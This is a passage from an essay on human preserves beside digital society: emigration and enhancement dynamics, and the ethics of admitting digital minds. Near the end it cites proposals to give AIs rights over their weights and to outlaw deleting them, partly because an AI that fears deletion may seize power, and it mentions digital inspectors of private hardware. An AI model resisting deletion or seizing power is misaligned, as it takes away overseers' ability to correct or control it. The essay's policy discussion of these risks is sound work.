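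American data provide better evidence. The number of people in the United States who gave their race as Marshallese, alone or with another, rose from 16,257 in 2010 to 36,857 in 2021. Births there explain some of the increase, but a rise of more than 20,000 is hard to explain without heavy emigration. Marianas Business Journal's *Out-migration depopulates Marshall Islands at a continuous and alarming rate* also reports that registrations for a basic income, which residents have good reason to complete, show the population still declining.

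RNZ's *Marshall Islands national census nears completion* reports that the country had a net loss of more than 11,000 people to migration between 2000 and 2009. The population still grew by 2,318 between the 1999 and 2011 censuses, because almost 1,500 babies were born in a typical year. Births fell to about 920 a year over the following decade, because fertility had dropped and many people of childbearing age had left. A preserve that tracked only its total population could therefore miss the first decades of an exodus.

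The islands are a poor guide to uploading. An emigrant in Auckland or Arkansas needs a job, a house and a doctor, and the cost of these limits how many people can go. An upload could be much cheaper to support. The emigrant can also go home to visit or retire, which an upload might not be able to do. Niue can replace a departing family with one from Tonga, but a preserve that is the only home for biological humans would have no other country to recruit from.

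The islands also had fewer people than many towns. A preserve of 10 million could lose a fifth of its residents and still keep some specialist clinics open. But if uploading adds a thousand years of life, residents would have a reason to leave that Niueans moving to New Zealand did not, so Pacific emigration rates may underestimate how many people would leave the preserve.

### When one departure leads to another

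So far we have assumed that each person leaves at a fixed rate, whatever the neighbours do. The brother's fear about the school assumes that some departures lead to others. A school costs almost as much to run for sixty children as for eighty, and below some number it closes. A family that would have been happy to stay if the school had survived then leaves for its children's education.

A simple change to the earlier example shows how much this could matter. Let F be 2.1 again, and let 10% of each generation leave as long as the population is above 8 million. Below that, the preserve can no longer support its best hospitals and universities, and 30% leave. For the first three generations, the population is the same as it would be with a constant 10% leaving rate. It falls below 8 million in the fourth, and after ten generations about 1.3 million people remain, compared with 5.7 million at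 the constant rate.

Between 2011 and 2021, the two urban atolls of the Marshall Islands lost 16% of their people, while the smaller, rural ones lost 32%. Some of the rural people only moved to town, so not all of the rural loss was emigration. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if shrinking places lose their shops, teachers and boats first. RNZ's *Marshall Islands census numbers show heavy out-migration* reports that the country's school enrollment fell by 17% in about six years.

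People who leave are harder to replace as partners than as teachers. Digital minds could teach the preserve's children or treat its patients, if the preserve allowed it, but they couldn't replace a partner for someone who wants to have children with another biological human. The atoll of Wotho had 88 residents in 2021, and a twenty-year-old there would have very few people her own age to choose from, some of them cousins. Anyone who leaves a preserve that small to look for a partner also reduces the choice for those who stay.

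Young people tend to leave first, so the population left behind grows older. In Niue, people aged sixty or over made up 13% of the population in 1997 and 22% in 2022. Each working adult then has more old people to support, which may make leaving more attractive. In a preserve where nobody aged, this pressure would disappear, but the shortage of partners would remain.

### When the most able leave first

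People who leave may also differ in ability from people who stay. The best evidence comes from the kibbutzim, about 270 communities in Israel that traditionally shared their members' income equally. A kibbutz gave a talented engineer the same income as an unskilled worker, so the engineer had more to gain by moving to the city.

In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky (2008) compared kibbutzim before and after a financial crisis in the late 1980s that hurt some far more than others. He found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, and that fewer people left the richer kibbutzim. Members owned the houses, factories and other property in common and had to give up their share if they left, so those who left a richer kibbutz gave up more.

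In *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, Abramitzky followed people who joined or left kibbutzim. Those who left were better educated than the members who stayed, and leavers with little schooling later earned more than their education predicted. People who joined had been earning less than similar people who didn't, especially if they were well educated. To protect themselves, the kibbutzim put applicants through long trial periods, according to Stanford Magazine.

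These data come from the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995, and *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which the Bank of Israel published, advises caution in applying them to other periods. Many kibbutzim were in crisis in the 1980s and 1990s and had begun to doubt equal sharing, so able members may have been unusually ready to leave.

Able people could feel a stronger pull to leave a preserve than to leave a kibbutz, because employers in the economy Hanson describes would copy the most capable uploads. A single brilliant engineer could fill a thousand jobs, so employers would compete fiercely for her and might have no use for an average one. If the preserve lost its best surgeons and teachers this way, life there could get worse long before its population fell much. This risk would be smaller if digital minds were already so much better than any human that nobody recruited humans for their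 skills.

Common property kept members in the kibbutz, but it might not keep people from leaving a preserve by uploading. A family leaving a kibbutz needed another house at once and had no savings to buy one. An upload doesn't need a house, so if a law took the woman's house, she would lose something she could no longer live in. She would lose more if she could otherwise have sold it to the digital mind next door, but a preserve that wanted to avoid swamping would probably forbid that sale. Common property would still give people who wanted to leave in their own bodies a strong reason to stay.

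The findings about people who joined a kibbutz also bear on who would return. Someone who has prospered in digital society has less reason to go home than someone who can't pay for her hardware. The preserve might then lose its most successful people and get back those who did badly in digital society. That is no reason to refuse them, but a hundred returning residents might not be able to fill the jobs of the hundred who had left.

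### When critics leave

The people who leave the preserve may also be the ones who would have fixed its problems. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) describes two ways people can respond when a firm, an organisation or a country gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is simpler because a person can just go, whereas voice takes argument, patience and other people.

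Exit often weakens voice. If a public school deteriorates, the parents who care most about education are likely to be the first to move their children to a private one, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively. The families who remain then have less chance of getting the school improved. The brother in the preserve might lose his sister in the same way. If she organised the petition to save their school, her departure would do more damage than the loss of most other residents.

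Hirschman himself left Germany as a young Jewish man after Hitler took power. Heins (2020) quotes him as writing that most of the young emigrated and left behind a "severely weakened" community. Hirschman wondered whether the book had grown out of repressed guilt. But he also wrote that effective protest was no longer possible, whether people stayed or left. When voice has no chance of working, exit doesn't deprive the people who stay of a reform they might otherwise have won.

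East Germany is the best-known test of his theory. About 2.7 million people left for the West between the state's founding in 1949 and August 1961, when the government closed the border in Berlin and began building the Wall. The country had roughly 18 million people, so it lost a little over 1% of them a year, close to the rate in the example of people who don't age. Many of those who left were young and skilled. Some had opposed the government and, once in the West, could no longer organise against it at home.

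This supports the view that exit weakens protest, but East Germany's collapse does not. In 1989 East Germans began leaving in large numbers through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Crowds gathered in Leipzig every Monday from 25 September to 18 December. According to Lohmann, more than 300,000 people took part on 6 November, and the Wall fell a few days later. Hirschman (1993) concluded that exit and protest had together brought down the regime, although people had earlier treated them mainly as alternatives.

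*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) explains how exit could help protest. People who are unhappy under a dictatorship don't know how many others feel the same, because it is dangerous to ask. When thousands left East Germany at once, everyone could see that discontent was widespread, and the crisis gave protesters a shared focus. Some marchers in Leipzig chanted that they were staying.

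The speed of departure therefore seems to matter, although one country is weak evidence. A government may welcome critics leaving a few at a time, but if a tenth of the population leaves in one summer, those who remain may be frightened into acting together. By this reasoning, a slow exodus from the preserve could be more dangerous than a fast one, because there would never be a week when people had to respond.

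But the residents of a preserve might have nobody to protest against. The marchers in Leipzig blamed their government, which could open the border, hold elections or resign. If people leave the preserve because digital society offers more, even an honest and competent government may have nothing to concede. Protest could still help with problems inside the preserve, such as bad schools or corrupt officials.

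The emigrants also differed from uploads. They moved to a country where people spoke their language and the law treated them as citizens, and after 1989 they could go home unchanged. Those who stayed could judge life in West Germany fairly well from its television, while the preserve's residents would have to judge a kind of life that no biological human can try.

East Germany still had most of its people when it ended on 3 October 1990 and its five states joined the Federal Republic. A preserve could similarly end with millions of people still living in it, if they grew tired of losing neighbours and voted to merge with digital society. The population formulas would not predict a merger of this kind.

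### Families that stay

Free exit won't necessarily empty a preserve. The earlier calculations assume that every child is equally likely to leave. If some families are much more attached to the preserve than others and pass that attachment on, the people most inclined to go leave first, and each generation contains a larger share of people who want to stay.

Suppose F is 2.1 and a population of 10 million is split into a group of 2 million and a group of 8 million. The smaller group loses 2% of each generation to exit, and the larger group loses 40%. In total, 32.4% of the first generation leaves. The table compares this mixed population with one in which every family loses 32.4% of each generation.

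| After this many generations | Attached families | Other families | Total | Total if all families lost 32.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 million | 8.0 million | 10.0 million | 10.0 million |
| 1 | 2.1 million | 5.0 million | 7.1 million | 7.1 million |
| 3 | 2.2 million | 2.0 million | 4.2 million | 3.6 million |
| 5 | 2.3 million | 0.8 million | 3.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 2.7 million | 0.08 million | 2.7 million | 0.3 million |

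After ten generations, about 2.7 million people remain, compared with about 325,000 in the uniform population. By then, 97% of the residents come from the attached families, and the total has started to rise. Extrapolating from the first generation's losses would have wrongly predicted an almost empty preserve.

Among people who don't age, those who most want to leave would go in the first decades, so the yearly leaving rate would fall even if the law didn't change. But the preserve would last forever only if that rate fell to zero or some people returned.

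The result depends on how reliably children inherit attachment, and small failures would undo it. The attached families grow by only 2.9% per generation. If three in every hundred of the children who stay grow up as restless as everyone else, the attached group slowly shrinks, unless enough children from other families become attached. The preserve might also lose residents who stay but change themselves so much that they no longer count as residents.

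The Amish are the closest real example of a community that grows even though its members are free to leave. They are Christians, mostly in the rural United States, who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. About 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) from Elizabethtown College's Young Center. Their population doubles about every twenty years, and at least 85% of their children join the church as young adults.

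Births explain most of this growth. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that an Amish woman has 6.1 children on average. At that rate, the Amish could lose two-thirds of each generation without shrinking. Since they lose only about 15%, each generation is roughly 2.6 times as large as the one before. Newcomers add almost nothing. Anderson found only 154 people who had joined from outside in seventy or eighty years, though Amish America's *Study* notes that his data mainly cover 2002 to 2011.

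It is harder to say why so many stay. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used a 1993 church directory to trace 3,768 adult children from a settlement in northeast Ohio. About 30% of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, but only 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. The share fell even as more of the men took jobs in factories or construction and young people met more outsiders. Greksa and Korbin suggest that this contact with the modern world may even have helped them judge the good and bad sides of both lives.

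Leaving also ran in families. At least one younger sibling left in 15% of families where the eldest child stayed, compared with 60% where the eldest left. Some parents may pass on their attachment better than others, which would help to preserve the community. But an older sister who has left may also show the younger ones how to leave and give them somewhere to sleep. In that case one departure causes another, and the preserve empties faster. The woman's brother might be more likely to upload simply because she had. Greksa and Korbin consider both explanations, but they can't tell from their directory how much each contributed.

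Selection probably doesn't explain the whole change in Ohio. In the example with two groups, the average leaving rate takes about eight generations to fall from 32% to 5%, but the Ohio settlement's rate fell that much in about one. Parents may also have begun raising their children differently, or Amish life may have become more comfortable, since a young man could now stay without buying a farm.

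Stricter Amish groups keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in Ohio in 2005 the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97%, the Old Order 86% and the more relaxed New Order 60%. These figures don't establish that a preserve should be strict, because people who dislike strict rules can move to a more relaxed congregation, which may then contain more people who were already inclined to leave. Strictness can also hold people through fear, so a high retention rate alone can't show how many are glad they stayed. The Amish shun anyone who leaves after joining the church, sometimes cutting them off from their families completely, and Okin would ask how free such members are to leave.

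Amish birth rates would also be hard for a preserve to accommodate. The Amish settle on new land as their population grows, and they founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, but a preserve might have fixed borders. If it began with 10 million people and doubled every twenty years, it would have more than 10 billion after two centuries. Its residents would eventually need to have fewer children or see most of them leave.

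If women in the preserve had 2.1 surviving children each, even the Amish retention rate of 85% would be too low. The preserve would shrink by about 11% every generation, and 10 million people would become 3.2 million after ten generations. It might also struggle to keep 85%. Amish people live to about 81 on average, a few years longer than other Americans, so a teenager who leaves gains a car and more schooling but not a longer life. If uploading works, a teenager who stays in the preserve could be giving up centuries of life.

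## Enhancement by people who stay

The preserve could keep more of its teenagers if residents could have the same drugs and implants as biological humans elsewhere, because fewer would need to leave to live longer. But a preserve can lose what its founders wanted to protect even if its people stay. The woman might stay on her street for two hundred years, changing a little every decade, until her brother found her as strange as any upload.

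### Small steps

Suppose the law lets residents improve their memories by up to 5% a year, so that nobody changes too much at once. Someone who uses the whole allowance will have twice the memory after about fourteen years and more than eleven times as much after fifty, even though no single year's change makes her a different kind of being.

Some philosophers recommend this route. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, presents moderate enhancement as a path to radical enhancement. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, favours it because people can evaluate each step before deciding on the next.

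Taking stock works less well if the steps change the people taking stock. Agar calls a change transformative if it gives someone good reason to value her experiences, beliefs or achievements differently. A resident who had taken twenty transformative steps would judge the next one by her new values. She and everyone else who voted on it might sincerely approve, even if they would all have refused it at the start.

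The law could stop this drift by measuring every change from a fixed starting point. In *Thoughts about our species’ future* (2010), Agar defines radical enhancement as raising human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". A preserve that adopted this definition would have to decide which year "currently" refers to. If officials compared each applicant with the best living human, the limit would rise whenever that person got a better implant.

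### Competition

Residents may also take steps that none of them wants. If the woman and an equally able neighbour apply for a job worth 10 to whoever gets it, each has an even chance, worth 5. An implant would make either of them the obvious choice over an unenhanced rival, but its price and surgical risk together amount to a loss of 3.

| | Neighbour doesn't enhance | Neighbour enhances |
|---|---|---|
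| **Woman doesn't enhance** | 5 each | Woman 0, neighbour 7 |
| **Woman enhances** | Woman 7, neighbour 0 | 2 each |

The woman does better with an implant whether her neighbour has none (7 instead of 5) or already has one (2 instead of 0). The neighbour reasons in the same way, so both have the surgery and end up with 2 each instead of 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When a better implant comes out the following year, they face the same choice again from a higher level.

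Both applicants would therefore have a reason to vote for a ban that applied to both. But each would also gain by secretly breaking it, so the ban would work only if inspectors could find the implants. Reducing the difference between winning and losing the job might be easier. In this example, an implant adds half of that difference to either applicant's expected result and costs 3, so neither would get one if the difference were less than 6. A preserve with fairly equal incomes could slow the race without inspecting anyone for implants, although the kibbutzim lost many of their most able members under equal sharing.

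The example does not hold for enhancements that benefit people even when everybody has them. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) quotes the bioethicist Søren Holm, who argues that greater height, strength or intelligence raises a person's social status only while most others lack it. Bostrom and Ord accept something close to this for height. If everyone grew four inches taller, it is not obvious that anyone would gain, and people would need new clothes, vehicles and buildings. But they see no reason why intelligence would lose its value if everyone had more of it, since it could still help people cure diseases and answer scientific questions.

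Health is the clearest case, because a sound heart is just as useful to the woman if her neighbours have sound hearts too. Suppose the implant also prevents dementia, and that this protection is worth 4 to each applicant. If both enhance, each gets 6 instead of the 5 they had without implants, so a ban would hurt them both. If the protection is worth only 1, each gets 3 and is worse off than without implants. Universal enhancement makes them better off only if the benefit that doesn't depend on beating anyone is greater than the cost.

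A memory implant might win the woman a job at her neighbour's expense, and it might also let her learn Greek or remember her grandmother's voice. Because the same device would probably bring both kinds of benefit, lawmakers couldn't simply ban competitive enhancements and permit the others.

### Parents who choose for their children

Competition may be fiercer among parents. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) describes the biologist Lee Silver's prediction that parents will buy genetic advantages for their children much as they now pay for early education. Silver thinks this could eventually divide humanity into two species, the "GenRich" and the "naturals". According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar warned in an earlier book, *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), that parents who all wanted the "best" traits could make their children more alike.

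Annas and his co-authors propose a treaty to prevent such a split. Its first article would oblige states to ban starting a pregnancy with embryos or reproductive cells deliberately given an inheritable genetic change. Another article would ban reproductive cloning, and no state could opt out of either. Annas and his colleagues think that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humans, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide.

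They fear violence above all. Genetically altered people might regard the unaltered as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and the unaltered might attack first. They argue that human rights rest on a common humanity that a new species would not share. Their prediction of violence is speculative, though humans have enslaved one another over much smaller differences. Blackford doubts that enhancement would necessarily divide people so sharply, but he too thinks enhancement should not weaken the empathy that humans generally feel for each other. Rights that depended on species would be inadequate anyway in a world that already contained digital minds.

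Existing law gives the treaty's boundary some support. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* points out that the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, is unusual among binding human rights agreements because it protects the human species as well as individuals and society. According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), more than 50 countries had laws or regulations against heritable editing, including 29 that had ratified the convention.

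Moravec's penalty of banishment presupposes that a person chose to exceed the limits. A child born in the preserve with edited genes, unlike an enhanced adult, made no such choice, and she may know no other home. Banishing her would take away her home because of something her parents did. The law could punish the parents instead, but she would still grow up in the preserve and might pass her edited genes on to her own children.

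### What enhancement might take away

Agar thinks that people who enhance themselves radically may lose much of what makes their lives worth living. He holds that an experience or way of life can be valuable to one species and worthless to another. Bronstein illustrates this with chimpanzees, who enjoy picking lice from each other's hair. Few humans share that pleasure, and radically enhanced people might care as little for human friendships, music or meals. Agar also fears that they would be so powerful that they would not need to treat humans as equals. For example, people with centuries left to live might see good reason to test medicines on people with only decades left.

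In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more concerned with equality. He thinks human dignity rests on a shared nature in which reason, emotion, moral choice and other qualities form a whole. He fears that if biotechnology gave people different natures, they would lose the basis for treating one another as equals.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan answers that human nature contains bad as well as good. In a passage from *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that Blackford quotes, he sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts as long as that doesn't endanger the good ones. Buchanan also points out that evolution selects only weakly against harm that comes after people have had their children, so the decline of old age is no sign of nature's wisdom. But Fukuyama has argued that the good parts are bound up with the bad, and that people who never felt jealousy would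 never feel love. If he is right, a resident who removed her jealousy could damage her marriage without meaning to. Nobody knows how common such links are, which is a reason to try small changes first and watch what happens.

Blackford also replies to Agar that people already make choices that change their values, such as becoming a parent or a soldier, and that many of them want to be open to such change. Bostrom and Ord similarly note that nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up, although they become very different people. But children can see what adults are like. Blackford concedes that the first radically enhanced people would have no such examples to follow, so he recommends caution.

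### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that many people oppose enhancement simply because they prefer whatever already exists. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. About 60% of the customers with the more reliable service and 58% of those with the cheaper, less reliable service preferred to keep what they had. Fewer than 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

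Their reversal test applies to anyone who thinks that more of some quality, such as intelligence, would make the world worse. They ask whether less of it would make the world better. Anyone who says no should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Sometimes there is a good explanation. For example, evolution may have made the human heart about the right size for the body, and changing everyone's height would be more trouble than it was worth.

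A second version, the double reversal test, begins with a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that restores people to their former intelligence, and most of us would accept it. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become cleverer than they were before the disaster unless they damage their brains on purpose. Hardly anyone would think they should do that. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even without the poison.

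The test challenges a preserve that bans longer lives. Bostrom and Ord note that the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about much longer lifespans but didn't want shorter ones, and never explained why the present length should be best. The brother could answer that he doesn't think it is best. He wants one place where people live roughly as humans have lived, and anyone who prefers another life can find it in digital society. Bostrom and Ord judge overall consequences, and a world may be better for containing such a place even if its residents could each live longer. This answer is weaker for a resident who is dying at eighty and doesn't want to leave her family for digital society.

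Bostrom and Ord also admit that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. The test is therefore a stronger objection to a preserve that forbids any improvement than to one that sets a distant outer limit. However, they also imagine a series of poisonings and cures that ends with people far cleverer than today, and ask at which point anyone should have refused. But being unable to name that point doesn't mean there should be no limit. We have speed limits even though nobody can say which extra mile an hour makes a road dangerous.

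### Where the boundary could run

The preserve could draw its boundary in at least five ways. The table applies each to a brain implant that lets a paralysed patient control a computer, a treatment that greatly extends life, and an implant that improves a healthy person's memory.

| Boundary | Implant for paralysis | Greatly extended life | Memory implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | Allowed | Depends on whether ageing is a disease | Not allowed |
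| Normal human range | Probably allowed | Not allowed beyond the longest human life | Allowed up to the best human memory |
| Reversible changes only | Allowed if surgeons can remove it | Allowed if ageing resumes when treatment stops | Allowed if surgeons can remove it |
| No heritable changes | Allowed | Allowed unless it alters embryos, eggs or sperm | Allowed |
| Limited artificial share of the brain | Allowed | Allowed if the brain stays biological | Allowed if the device is small |

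A preserve that allowed only therapy would have trouble classifying some treatments, though Fukuyama favours using the distinction between therapy and enhancement in regulation. A vaccine improves a healthy person's defences, but few preserves would ban it. Blackford notes that a growing number of biomedical researchers treat ageing itself as a disease. If officials agreed, extending life to a thousand years would count as therapy, even though the same rule would ban a slight improvement to memory.

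A limit based on the normal human range depends on an enhancement's results instead of the reasons for it. The limit on lifespan could be that of Jeanne Calment, a French woman who lived from 1875 to 1997. Agar's examples of the edge of human ability include Calment, Albert Einstein and the sprinter Usain Bolt. But a resident who matched all three would be within the range on every measure and still be unlike anyone who has ever lived, so the law would have to limit combinations of abilities as well as single ones.

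Reversibility is useful for someone who wants to try a change, but it makes a poor boundary. A surgeon could remove the woman's memory implant after forty years, but she might lose her memories of her children's early lives. Someone who stops a treatment for ageing will grow old, but she will still have lived three centuries. Ordinary life also includes many permanent changes, such as learning to read.

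A ban on heritable changes is fairly clear and protects people who can't consent, but it would do little to stop adults from enhancing themselves. Parents could also give every newborn an implant, generation after generation, without altering a gene. The treaty that Annas and colleagues propose has no exception for an edit that would spare a child a fatal disease.

The artificial share of the brain is a bad guide to ability, since a tiny device could connect its owner to a data centre, while a stroke patient might have a third of her brain replaced and be no cleverer than before. But a limit on that share would matter a great deal if the preserve were insurance against the possibility that computers can't be conscious, because residents with mostly artificial brains would share the risk the preserve was supposed to avoid. If its main purpose were to keep neighbours roughly equal, a limit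 on abilities would make more sense. The founders would have to decide what they were protecting before choosing a limit.

Moravec's "broad human bounds" leave this open. He permits some improvement but excludes major growth and "robotic conversion". The patient's implant would probably pass, since he lists pacemakers and hearing aids as early forms of enhancement. He gives no maximum lifespan, so a resident couldn't tell whether she may live to 150 or to 1,000. The memory implant is even harder to judge, because he permits improvements to intelligence but at some point forbids adding machinery. Under his rules, a resident who misjudged the limit could lose her home, income and vote, which makes the vagueness harder to accept than if the penalty were a fine.

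### When modest wishes lead to emigration

A clear and strict boundary would avoid that uncertainty, but it could drive out people who wanted to change very little. Suppose women in the preserve have 2.1 surviving children each. In each generation, 4% of people want to join digital society whatever the rules are, and another 10% would stay if they could have somewhat better memories or another thirty years of life. If the law allows these changes, 96% stay, and a population of 10 million grows slightly over ten generations. If the law forbids them and the other 10% leave too, only 86% stay, and the population falls to about 3.6 million.

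The real difference could be smaller. Some people would go without the implant rather than leave their families, and others might get the implant and then want more. Strict Amish groups also keep most of their children, but a member who dislikes the rules may be able to join a more relaxed congregation nearby. If the whole preserve had one strict limit, a woman who wanted a slightly better memory would have no such alternative. Districts with different limits could give her one, as long as an outer limit applied to them all.

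## The entry of digital minds into human domains

A preserve that keeps losing residents will have empty houses, and a digital mind that wants one can pay well for it. But if the mind has never lived in the preserve, it has no right of return. It has to persuade the residents either that they owe entry to a stranger or that they would gain by granting it.

### The case for open borders

The political theorist Joseph Carens made the best-known argument for admitting strangers, though he had only humans in mind. In *Aliens and Citizens* (1987), he compares citizenship of a rich country to a feudal title, because people inherit it without earning it and it greatly improves their lives. He argues that three rival theories of justice all favour open borders. If people have strong property rights, as Nozick believed, the state shouldn't stop a farmer from hiring a foreigner or selling her a field.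 A utilitarian has to count what migrants gain as well as what residents lose, and migrants from poor countries gain a great deal. The philosopher John Rawls asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. Carens thinks people who also didn't know where they would be born would insist on freedom to move, because moving might be essential to the life they wanted.

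The comparison with feudalism mostly fails when a digital mind applies to enter a human preserve, because the residents would probably be poorer than the applicant. A human who wants to join digital society looks more like the peasant outside the castle. Anyone who wants a preserve can't accept the utilitarian argument for admitting digital minds, because if digital minds get more welfare from land than humans do, the same argument supports giving them the whole territory.

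Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, extend Rawls's veil of ignorance to people who don't know whether they will be human or AI. They use it to support a right to continued existence, but it can also be applied to borders. A digital mind that can't enter the preserve can still live in digital society, while a human who lost the preserve might have nowhere else to go. Someone who didn't know which she would be would worry more about losing the preserve, so she would probably accept a closed border with exceptions for digital minds in danger.

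The argument from property holds up best. If the owner of the house next door wants to sell and the bidder wants to buy, then on Nozick's view they don't need the brother's permission, unless earlier owners agreed to a ban like the one in Tegmark's human-only zones. But this claim belongs to the seller, and the bidder only benefits from it.

Carens also allows a state to limit immigration if it has good evidence that the number of immigrants would destroy public order, since everyone would then lose their freedom. He expected this exception to matter little in practice, but it would matter far more for digital minds that can copy themselves.

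### Freedom to refuse

In *Immigration and Freedom of Association* (2008), the philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman replies to arguments like Carens's by holding that freedom to associate includes freedom to refuse. A woman may turn down every suitor, and a congregation may decide who joins it. Wellman thinks a legitimate state may likewise turn away every would-be immigrant, including refugees. He accepts that rich states have duties to refugees, but thinks they may fulfil those duties by helping people where they live.

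Sarah Fine objected in 2010 that a state isn't much like a marriage. A man whose proposal is rejected can stay in town, but a state that rejects an immigrant also keeps her off a large piece of land where she may have serious reasons to live. Her objection has less force against a small preserve surrounded by a vast digital society, especially since a digital mind could visit remotely. But Wellman's advice to help refugees abroad instead of admitting them suits powerful states better than a preserve, which could hardly rescue a digital mind from an abusive owner who thinks a thousand times faster than the preserve's police.

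David Miller thinks people need only an adequate range of options, so he concludes that nobody has a general human right to immigrate. In *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016), he argues that citizens have an interest in steering how their society changes over time, including its population size and public culture. He thinks they still owe applicants a reason for refusing them, and that race is not an acceptable reason.

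Miller's argument applies closely to a human preserve, because digital minds that multiplied after entering could take control of its future within a few years. A digital mind seeking entry could answer that refusing it because it runs on a computer is no better than refusing a human because of her skin colour.

### Equal status and unequal treatment

Bostrom and Shulman would partly agree with the bidder. They propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that runs their minds, such as neurons or silicon. They propose a similar principle for origins, so a mind that engineers built would matter as much as one that developed from childhood, if the two were otherwise alike.

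Both principles apply only to beings that are otherwise alike, which limits what the bidder can get from them. Bostrom and Shulman think some digital minds could have a higher moral status than any human, and the principles wouldn't protect the brother from a neighbour who claimed that status. Bostrom and Shulman also mention a possible exception, based on the philosopher Mary Ann Warren's view that babies and pets matter more than their abilities alone would justify, because of their relationships with others. If such relationships gave humans a special place in the preserve, as the brother might hope, they would give his uploaded sister one too.

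Digital minds and humans could have equal status and still be treated differently. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a doctor may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients because she will benefit for longer, and that parents may put their own children first. Digital minds are also much easier to copy, so they may need different rules about reproduction. On this reasoning, a law that excluded minds because they run on silicon would be unjust, but a law that excluded anyone able to make a thousand adult copies of themselves within days could be fair, and it would also have to apply to any human with that ability.

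A harder case is a robot that can't be copied. Alexander and Simon suggest that identity might be easiest to establish for a robot that keeps its long-term memory in its own hardware, shares that hardware with no other mind and has no backup. If the bidder is such a robot, thinks at human speed and earns an ordinary salary, most of the practical reasons for excluding it disappear. The residents could still say they want a community of biological humans, as a monastery wants monks, and Wellman would probably accept that. Miller's rule against racial selection seems to support admitting the robot, but his concern for public culture is a reason to exclude it if the preserve's way of life depends on most residents being born, eating and growing old. One robot would hardly threaten that way of life, so the residents could defend a limit on the number of robots more easily than a complete ban.

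### Four applicants

If the woman has uploaded and wants to live beside her brother, he has a claim of his own, whether or not the preserve recognises her right of return. Carens argues in his later work that family reunification rests mainly on the interests of the relative who already lives in the country, since nobody should have to choose between home and family. Wellman thinks banning immigrants of a particular race would wrong citizens of that race. The preserve has no digital citizens, but a ban on uploads would imply to the brother that his sister is unfit to live on his street. His claim covers her and perhaps a spouse she has met outside, but not obviously ten copies of her.

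A digital mind fleeing abuse can claim entry to the preserve without having a relative there or a useful skill. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison, torture or alter a mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing, and they compare some software piracy to kidnapping. Miller and Carens both give refugees a much stronger claim to admission than people who want a better job. The preserve may also be the one place whose rulers have no commercial use for the mind. But the refugee needs safety more than it needs to live in the preserve, so a protected computer elsewhere might meet its claim.

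A worker's claim is weaker at first, partly because many digital minds could do their jobs remotely. Patients who need a surgeon may have a stronger argument for admitting a digital one than the surgeon itself has. The worker's claim grows once it settles, since Carens thinks that people who live somewhere long enough become members of the society regardless of their legal status. But a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would live through five years in under two days. If the preserve counted subjective time, a digital surgeon could demand citizenship within two days of arriving.

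The surgeon's willingness to work on poor terms wouldn't be enough to justify them either. Bostrom and Shulman think AIs that can give informed consent should work only with that consent, but they don't think consent alone is enough to protect these AIs. Engineers could design a mind to agree, or one unusually compliant worker could copy itself until the copies formed a huge exploited class.

The investor has the weakest claim of the four. It can put its money almost anywhere, and it doesn't lose its home or family if the preserve refuses. The investor could still be the hardest applicant to turn away, because the brother's neighbour wants the money.

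### A right to leave for good

Unlike a human refugee, a digital mind can escape and still leave a copy of itself behind. A woman who flees a cruel employer and crosses a border has got away. If a digital mind sends itself to the preserve but its employer keeps a backup from the day before, the employer can start that backup and continue the abuse, and the restarted mind may remember planning to escape.

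MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that, because digital people are easy to revive from saved copies, the law might recognise their right to exit certain conditions permanently. This would forbid anyone from reloading a copy that had objected to being reloaded. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue. But they don't favour granting as many rights as possible, because some would give digital people more legitimate power and so make it easier for them to take over.

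A permanent exit right would have to apply wherever a digital mind's backups are stored, which will usually be outside the preserve. Border officers could shelter one copy but not free the others. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes giving AIs legal ownership of the computing resources they need and of their weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned. An employer would then have no lawful claim to the backups. The paper also proposes making it a crime to delete a digital agent. The main aim of these proposals is to prevent a violent takeover, since an AI that nobody may legally delete has less reason to seize power.

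Enforcement would still require someone to look inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern any hardware that could house a digital mind. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would search the whole machine, report whether it found a crime, and forget everything else. A preserve would need such inspectors even if it admitted no digital minds, because a resident could hold one prisoner on a computer at home.

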